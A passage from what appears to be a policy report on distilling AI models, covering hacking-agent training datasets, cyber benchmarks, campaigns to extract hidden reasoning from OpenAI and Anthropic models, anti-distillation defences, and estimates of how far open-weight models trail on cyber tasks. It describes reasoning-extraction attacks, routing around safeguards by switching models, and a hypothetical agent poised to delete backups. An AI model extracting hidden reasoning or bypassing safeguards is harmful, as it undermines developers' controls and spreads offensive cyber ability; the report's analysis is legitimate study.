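The average almost doubled, and the team had not used the last five tests to design the dataset, so distillation carries over to work with tools. The student still trailed its teacher, GLM-4.7, by about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, where Z.ai had reported 73.8%, and by about 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Z.ai had reported 41%. It trailed GPT-5.3-Codex by about 51 points on Terminal-Bench, where OpenAI had reported 77.3%. These gaps are approximate because developers use different test software.

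The OpenThoughts-Agent project has also published *AgentTrove*, a collection of almost 1.7 million agent records from 219 datasets. Some of the records come from OpenAI's closed models. Anyone can train on the collection without running a teacher model or building an environment.

### Learning from hacking puzzles

Capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs, are legal hacking puzzles. Organisers hide a short code, the "flag", in a deliberately flawed program or an encrypted file, and contestants submit it to prove they have solved the puzzle. A program can check the flag, which makes CTFs convenient for training. But organisers usually shut down their servers after a competition, so the environments disappear.

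Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) worked around this in *Cyber-Zero* by doing without environments. They collected 6,188 of contestants' published solutions, had the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 simulate both the contestant and the contestant's computer, and kept 9,464 of the resulting records in which the simulated contestant found the right flag. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same researchers used real environments. They rebuilt 658 puzzles from an archive at Arizona State University, and DeepSeek-V3 and another open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of them. The team trained on 486 of the successful records.

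The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved in one attempt. InterCode-CTF has puzzles at high-school level, NYU CTF at university level and Cybench at professional level. The last column covers all 323 puzzles.

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| CTF-Dojo-32B, 486 records | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
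| Cyber-Zero-32B, 9,464 records | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (main teacher) | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 81.3 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

Smaller students improved as well. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3% to 18.9% with CTF-Dojo and to 23.2% with Cyber-Zero.

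Both 32-billion-parameter students beat DeepSeek-V3 overall, which is unusual for distillation. The published solutions probably explain much of this, because in both projects the teacher received hints based on them. The records therefore contained some of the solution writers' skill as well as DeepSeek-V3's own. The students did worse than their teacher on the hardest puzzles, those in Cybench. Each student solved seven and DeepSeek-V3 solved 11, though Cybench has only 40 puzzles.

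The comparison also overstates how well the students did against closed models, because it left out the strongest closed models of the time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Closed models have since moved well beyond solving puzzles. By spring 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

Training on ordinary software repair did not help with these puzzles. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which other researchers had trained to fix bugs, solved 12.7% of the puzzles, compared with 23.2% for its base model. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none, mainly because it no longer followed instructions properly. Training on Cyber-Zero's records raised the larger model's score to 26.3%. The low scores seem to result from narrow training on one kind of task, and they don't show that coding skill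 is useless for hacking. OpenThoughts-Agent's broader mixture improved results on tasks as different as medical records and finance.

### From puzzles to real software

A high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can find flaws in real software. A puzzle's designer guarantees an exploitable flaw and usually keeps the program small, while real projects can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no known flaw. There is a hint of this difference in Cyber-Zero's results, where adding more training puzzles improved the high-school scores much more than the professional ones. Neither Amazon project tested its student models on real software. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which puzzle training transferred poorly to real software.

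The main successors of 2026 therefore train on flaws in real projects. Many report results on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model receives the source code and a description of a flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight GLM-5.2 as the teacher and gave it written guidance on how to analyse a program. They then trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on only the records that passed an automatic check. The table shows CyberGym results with one hour per task.

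| Model | CyberGym |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (base) | 29.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (teacher) | 43.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 51.7 |
| OpenAegis (student) | 58.1 |

The student, OpenAegis, nearly doubled its base model's score and beat its teacher by almost 15 points, without receiving the guidance during the test. The guidance alone can't account for the lead, because GLM-5.2 reached only 46.5% with guidance, although the model had 15 minutes per task instead of an hour. Selecting successful records may account for some of the lead, and so may the similarity between training and test, which both draw on flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software. The gain could be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of software.

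CyberForge, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, is about repairing software flaws. The researchers planted flaws in 80 open-source projects and kept 1,034 that a program could confirm. They collected 1,194 records of successful attempts from the closed model GPT-5.4-mini and 880 from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. The next table shows the percentage of 150 real flaws in SEC-bench that each student repaired.

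| Student | Before training | Gemma 4 31B as teacher | GPT-5.4-mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.0%, only slightly higher than its best student. The 31-billion-parameter model also improved by training on its own successful records, without a stronger teacher. The smallest model gained least, and could no longer solve any of the nine tasks it had solved before training. Training on too little data also hurt performance. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 3.6% after training on only 220 records, less than half its original score.

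Lbath and colleagues also worked out where the gains came from, using

score = c × v + (1 − c) × u

where *c* is the share of tasks on which the model tests its repair, *v* its success rate on those tasks and *u* its success rate on the rest. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter model tested its repairs on 20.7% of tasks. Afterwards it did so on 82.7%, while *v* hardly changed. It had learned to check its work, much as students of mathematics traces do. The 31-billion-parameter model already tested its repairs on 92.7% of tasks, and most of its gain came from a ten-point rise in *v*. With the larger model, then, the records seem to have improved the repairs themselves as well as the routine.

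The largest of these datasets, with 164,269 verified records of programming, puzzles and real software flaws, comes from a seven-person team (Li, W and colleagues, 2026, *Feyospace-v1*). The team trained three open-weight models on the records and reports average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on several sets of puzzles. Their best model scored 63.24% on CyberGym and ranked tenth on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 1 September 2026.

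These results are good evidence that small groups can distil the ability to reproduce and repair known flaws, but not that the student models can carry out attacks. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, and causing a crash is much easier than taking control of a computer. A real intrusion also involves many linked steps, which evaluators test on cyber ranges.

### Long tasks and reinforcement learning

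Gains tend to shrink as tasks get longer. OpenAegis scored 58.1% on CyberGym overall but 48.7% on its longer tasks. Whenever the text of a task filled 90% of what the model could read at once, the model replaced it with a summary of its findings and failed attempts. When it kept the full history instead, its score on long tasks fell to 40.2%. Models that aren't distilled also struggle with long tasks. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026), the best agent tested on realistic puzzles completed an average of 35% of the intermediate steps, and the agents did worst when they had to adapt over a long task.

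Reinforcement learning should help here, because the student practises on its own mistakes. Raoof and colleagues tested this on 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| About 10,000 agent records | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| The same records, then reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

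Reinforcement learning alone did little because the untrained model finished too few tasks to earn rewards often. After fine-tuning on records, the model succeeded often enough to learn from its attempts, and reinforcement learning added 12 points on SWE-bench and doubled the Terminal-Bench score. The model trained both ways averaged 27.9% over all seven benchmarks, about the same as one fine-tuned on 100,000 records (27.4%). Reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks therefore raised the average about as much as fine-tuning on 90,000 more records.

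A set of short, self-contained programming problems worked best for reinforcement learning, though it had ranked 85th of the 95 sources of records for distillation. SWE-smith, which ranked first for distillation, came sixth of eight for reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues suggest that the short problems were at a useful level of difficulty, where more effort led to better results. After training on them, the model used 31% more tool calls per task and corrected itself more often. But rewards eventually collapsed as the model's attempts grew longer and ran out of time, so the team used a version saved before the collapse. The team did not try the method on the 32-billion-parameter model.

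Cybersecurity projects are now combining training on traces with reinforcement learning. *Antares* (2026) describes a flaw-locating model trained first on traces from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and then with reinforcement learning. *Mastermind* (2026) addresses rare rewards by giving partial credit for milestones in CyberGym tasks.

### What agent records cost

The final training run is still fairly cheap. The table uses the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. The figure for OpenThinker-Agent-32B is estimated from the length of the records and five passes over the data, the same method used for DeepSeek's students.

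| Training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| s1, final run | 6.9 | $14 |
| Sky-T1, final run | 152 | $304 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, one 8B experiment | 160 | $320 |
| OpenThinker-Agent-32B, final run | about 1,000 | about $2,000 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, 8B reinforcement learning | 1,104 | $2,208 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, comparing 95 task sources | 15,200 | $30,400 |

The reported running time for OpenThinker-Agent-32B implies about 480 GPU-hours, which would require unusually efficient hardware. Whether or not that figure is accurate, a good software agent costs a few times as much to train as Sky-T1 did. Training costs for cybersecurity models vary more. *CT0* (2026) describes a specialist model with about 4 billion parameters, trained by on-policy distillation from a larger open-weight model in "a few GPU-days on one workstation". Yang and colleagues used 256 GPUs to train OpenAegis, a model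 about 100 times larger.

Most of the extra expense comes before training, in building environments and collecting successful records. Setting up a single CTF puzzle by hand can take an expert an hour, so CTF-Dojo's 658 puzzles would take about 16 working weeks. Zhuo and colleagues automated the job with a language model, and 98% of the resulting environments worked. CyberForge needed 16,172 attempts to produce 1,034 usable flaws. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Kimi K2.5 had up to four tries at each of 10,000 tasks in ordinary desktop and other software, which yielded only about 2,000 usable records. A teacher model producing mathematics solutions also fails on some attempts, but each failure uses only tokens, while a failed agent attempt may also occupy a computer for an hour.

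Later groups can avoid much of this expense, as they can with reasoning traces. CyberForge and CyberFactory have published their tasks, so a new teacher can attempt them as soon as its weights are released. However, tasks it can't solve will yield no usable records.

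## Copying hidden reasoning from closed models

API controls can act on only one step in a distillation cascade, the training of an open-weight student on a closed model's text. Once the student's weights are public, later developers don't need to contact the closed model's owner. OpenAI and Anthropic protect this step partly by hiding their models' reasoning traces. In 2026 both companies reported that outsiders had obtained hidden traces, and both tightened their defences.

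### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a coordinated campaign had made its models' hidden reasoning visible. The operators manipulated the models through the same service that ordinary customers use. OpenAI said they did not break its encryption, get into a database or reach other users' stored conversations.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts of the same type from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation.

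At the July peak, users sent an average of about four prompts each over two days, so few of these accounts would have stood out by volume. OpenAI had to recognise a pattern that thousands of them shared. Its figures don't show how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded. If most did, those two days produced about as many traces as NovaSky used to train Sky-T1.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but says it doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told the reporter it would share nothing further "for security reasons". The news site CyberScoop, which published the article, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim,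 though it may well be true.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that had exposed the reasoning. Outside researchers had reported a similar flaw to the company in August. OpenAI says other developers' models have the same weakness, and it has shared what it learned with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI companies.

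### Exact traces against summaries

Hiding a reasoning trace is worthwhile only if a student model learns more from it than from what users can already see. OpenAI tested this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. A teacher model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September release, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on the reasoning summaries that users see and another on the exact traces. Both copies then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

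The table lists scores from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get exploiting known flaws in browsers and other programs, and SEC-bench Pro is another test of cyber ability. The token limits use a weighted count of the student's output.

| Test | Token limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
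| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With a high token limit, the student trained on exact traces scored about 10 points higher on ExploitBench and 8 points higher on SEC-bench Pro than the student trained on summaries. When OpenAI allowed only about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. Exact traces probably teach a student to reason at length, which hurts its performance when it has to stop early. An attacker who can afford long runs would not face that limit.

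Reinforcement learning affected scores more than the choice of training text did. It added 12 to 29 points at the higher token limit. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on exact traces had scored before it. Its final scores were 73% and 80% of the other student's final scores. Some of that ability must have come from the model both students started from, so the percentages don't measure how much the student learned from summaries. They do suggest that hiding traces reduces a copier's performance but doesn't prevent copying, provided the copier can also do reinforcement learning.

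The teacher's tasks were all legitimate, so a filter that blocks only harmful requests would have let them through. OpenAI concludes that a large supply of exact traces, even from permitted work, gives a student skills that carry over to other tasks. Anthropic goes further in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), saying its own research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the training exchanges contain little about either subject.

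Training on programming data doesn't always improve hacking ability. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, a model trained narrowly on software repair got worse at hacking puzzles. OpenAI's tasks included security work as well as programming, so we can't tell from its experiment how much the student model would have learned from programming traces alone. OpenAI also used only one student model, and plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods. For now, the experiment is moderate evidence that hiding exact traces slows the spread of hacking ability.

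### The earlier accusations against DeepSeek

American accusations of copying began when R1 came out. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, as Wildeford recounts in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by those models.

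The denial has some support, since R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples and OpenAI was already withholding o1's raw traces. But DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data contained many OpenAI answers, so the dispute is about whether DeepSeek collected such text deliberately.

OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that OpenAI also described DeepSeek employees writing code to access US models, and treats this as corroboration of the allegations Anthropic published later that month.

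### Anthropic's numbers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report added allegations against Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai (called Zhipu in China). The table combines both sets of allegations. The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals and assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

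| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
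| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. At its peak it sent almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, the cascade has already continued, because Qwen 3.5 was the base model for the CyberFactory student, OpenAegis, whose developers could benefit from Claude's reasoning without querying Claude.

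An exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and saved exchanges for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Part of this traffic was Claude answering customers in place of Moonshot's own model. Anthropic also says Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up traces it had already collected.

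Some of the companies also used Claude for jobs that require no hidden reasoning. DeepSeek had it grade answers, and the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Z.ai used it to score training data and write new tasks. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, so banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped the purchases.

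### How good the evidence is

Anthropic gave more detail than OpenAI about why it named particular companies. In February it said it had matched IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and that other companies had seen the same operators on their services. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

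These are good reasons to think the traffic came from the companies Anthropic names, but the records that support them are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the allegations to argue for limits on China's access to advanced chips. None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

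The US government has since backed the general charge. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned about distillation by six Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique in general. Anthropic says much the same, but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

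It is much harder to show how much the copying improved any particular model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much compute the developer has for training. One can't tell from the number of exchanges which outputs a company kept, how it used them or what its model could do beforehand. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from American models.

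Anthropic's allegation about Z.ai is the most relevant to the cyber lag. Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3 was released, Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag exercises and looked for a closed model to solve them. They first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but stopped using it because its cyber safeguards made the results worse. They then switched to another US company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees chose these two models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

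If this account is accurate, API controls can keep a particular model's hacking skills from being copied, but they did not stop Z.ai from getting such skills elsewhere. A closed developer's safeguards do little to preserve the cyber lag if a competitor with a similar model has weaker safeguards, or if the developer's own older models are less well protected.

### What the new defences achieve

OpenAI's November report also describes a test in which six AI models acted as attackers and tried to extract hidden reasoning. They knew only what an outside user could learn, and they adapted to the target's responses. Against GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at launch, they extracted reasoning about earlier questions 54.0% of the time. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

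OpenAI changed both the model and its defences between the two tests, so the tests don't show which change helped most. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trained the new model to recognise and refuse attempts to get at its reasoning, and added more filters on its inputs and outputs. OpenAI has also begun adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

Even a success rate of 0.2% could matter to a large campaign. A million attempts at that rate would produce 2,000 traces, twice as many as the s1 team used. At the old rate, they would have produced 540,000. But a million similar requests are much easier to notice than a thousand. OpenAI looks for accounts that behave alike and bans them in groups, and it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The lower success rate makes copiers easier to find, because they have to send more requests to get the same number of traces.

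On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a similar improvement, with early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 per cent. The range is wide, and Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. At Alibaba's reported peak of 3 million exchanges a day, a 99 per cent cut would still leave 30,000 a day, although Alibaba's traffic may have fallen by more or less than the average.

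Measures against copying also burden honest customers. OpenAI's newer models discard their stored reasoning if a customer's software changes an earlier part of a conversation, as many programs do to save space. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which is slower, costs more and can give worse answers. OpenAI advises developers to add to conversations without rewriting them, or to shorten them with its own tool. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its approval.

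Filters also stop some legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its rate of such mistakes below 0.1%, but acknowledges that it charges customers for requests it blocks. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's report gives no equivalent figure. Without one, it's hard to judge whether an extraction rate of 0.2% is good, since a filter could reach zero by blocking every request.

On the same day, OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid people from using its models to write training data or tasks for a competing model, grade or rank that model's answers, or select its training data. The ban applies even to someone who does this for another company and trains no model themselves. The rule gives OpenAI a clear reason to close an account, but it won't deter an organisation that is already using false identities.

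### What hiding the reasoning can't prevent

A student model can learn a lot from a closed model's commands and finished work without seeing any of its hidden reasoning. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4-mini's raw reasoning, but the best student that Lbath and colleagues trained on that model's records almost matched it at repairing software flaws. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning traces from a closed model's answers and summaries, and students learned from the reconstructions.

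The benefit varies between teachers and tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, another OpenAI model with hidden reasoning, was a poor teacher in the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments. Records of software repair may be easier to learn from without the reasoning than records of other command-line work, because they include the faulty code, the change and the passing test. Nobody has yet tested that explanation. A closed developer that hides the reasoning must still show the answers for the model to be useful to its customers.

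Hiding reasoning also disadvantages users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For example, an agent might be told to free up space on a company's server without deleting any backups. If it writes in its trace that the backups are the largest files and probably out of date, someone reading the trace can stop it before it issues the command, but a summary might leave that line out.

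O'Shei accepts that traces are not completely reliable. Customers can also make an agent ask permission before it deletes anything, which protects the backups whatever the trace contains. But the objection is still a good one for long tasks, where a person can't approve every command. Hiding the trace means only the developer can read all of it, which gives customers who want to read it themselves a reason to switch to an open-weight model.

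Some researchers have tried to let users see the trace while making it poor training material. One method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses each token. A model normally gives every candidate token a score *s* and picks it with a probability proportional to eˢ. Antidistillation sampling replaces this with

e^(s + λΔ)

where Δ estimates how much a student would suffer from training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The developer calculates Δ with a stand-in student, since it doesn't know which model a copier will train. If two tokens have equal scores and λΔ is 1 for one of them and 0 for the other, the chance of choosing the more harmful token rises from 50% to 73%. Over thousands of tokens, the trace becomes a worse lesson.

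The teacher's outputs also get worse, because it no longer picks the tokens it otherwise would. Increasing λ gives more protection but makes the model worse for paying customers. A copier's real student may also differ from the stand-in, so the harm to that student could be smaller than the developer expects.

None of these defenses work once a capable model's weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model could build antidistillation sampling into the program it publishes, but anyone running the weights can use another program that leaves it out.

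## How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

To measure the cyber lag, an evaluator gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, looks for the closed model that did equally well, and subtracts one release date from the other:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to score as high

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 131 days earlier, on 5 February. That is a lag of 4.3 months, the same figure the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives for this pair.

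Two models rarely tie exactly, so the measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) scored between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It trails by five months if the lag is counted from Opus 4.5, the first closed model that beat it, as AISI does, and by eight months if counted from GPT-5, the last one it beat.

Luck also makes the lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first model to pass a given score has often scored above its true ability by chance. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early pass.

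### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's first public estimate of the lag covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when they were released. It tested them on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task needs a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
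|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compared the average success rates. It chose these 70 from its full set of 96 so that it could compare the new models with older ones. GLM-5.2 matched both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, although the expert level has only eight tasks, too few to detect a small difference. When AISI ran the full set with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

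The second test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both tests but DeepSeek V4-Pro only on the short tasks, because DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the cyber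 range.

AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but treats the longer lag on ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The number of steps completed also doesn't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The new figure is clearly lower, but it is based on two models and covers only the levels of ability that open-weight models had already reached. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

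A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best closed models have just improved this much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI published later in July with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones". The best US models averaged 28.5 steps.

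The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. The next table compares task costs for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the tasks that both models in each pair solved every time.

| Model | One 100-million-token run on the range | One short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

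An attacker who needs only the short skills could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

AISI also says it has probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It adds that its ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected company network, because they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, and AISI tried again.

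### Epoch AI's cyber index

On 16 October 2026, Barry published an estimated lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The estimate comes from an index that combines many tests into a single score, so it can compare models that weren't all run on the same tests.

CAISI, the US centre that worked with AISI, uses a similar approach and explains the mathematics in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

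p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to place two models that took different tests on the same scale, as long as other models link those tests. CAISI applied this method to its own cyber results and also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which is good support for AISI's figure of about four months.

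Epoch AI's index draws on results that others have published. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the version it used in June, which had about fifteen benchmarks, including CyberGym, Cybench, ExploitBench, OpenAI's private cyber ranges and a set of flawed contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The team took the scores from leaderboards, developers' safety documents and, in some cases, published charts. It also adjusted for tasks that no model could fairly be expected to solve. For example, it found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws were described too vaguely, so it counted 95% as a perfect score.

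Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the October scores that matter for the lag.

| Model | Month | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | September 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the best closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old in mid-October. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI's method would count from the end of August, which gives a lag of four to five months. Most of the apparent difference between Epoch AI's estimate and AISI's figure for short tasks therefore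 comes from measuring the lag from different dates.

The index has some weaknesses. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The June version also included AISI's own hacking tasks and two of its ranges, so if the October version still does, the two estimates are not fully independent. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already found. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models weren't already scoring near the maximum.

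The lag in finding flaws could therefore be quite different, and it may be shorter. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This is only weak evidence, though, because recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than searching a whole project for it.

### Raschka's lag in days

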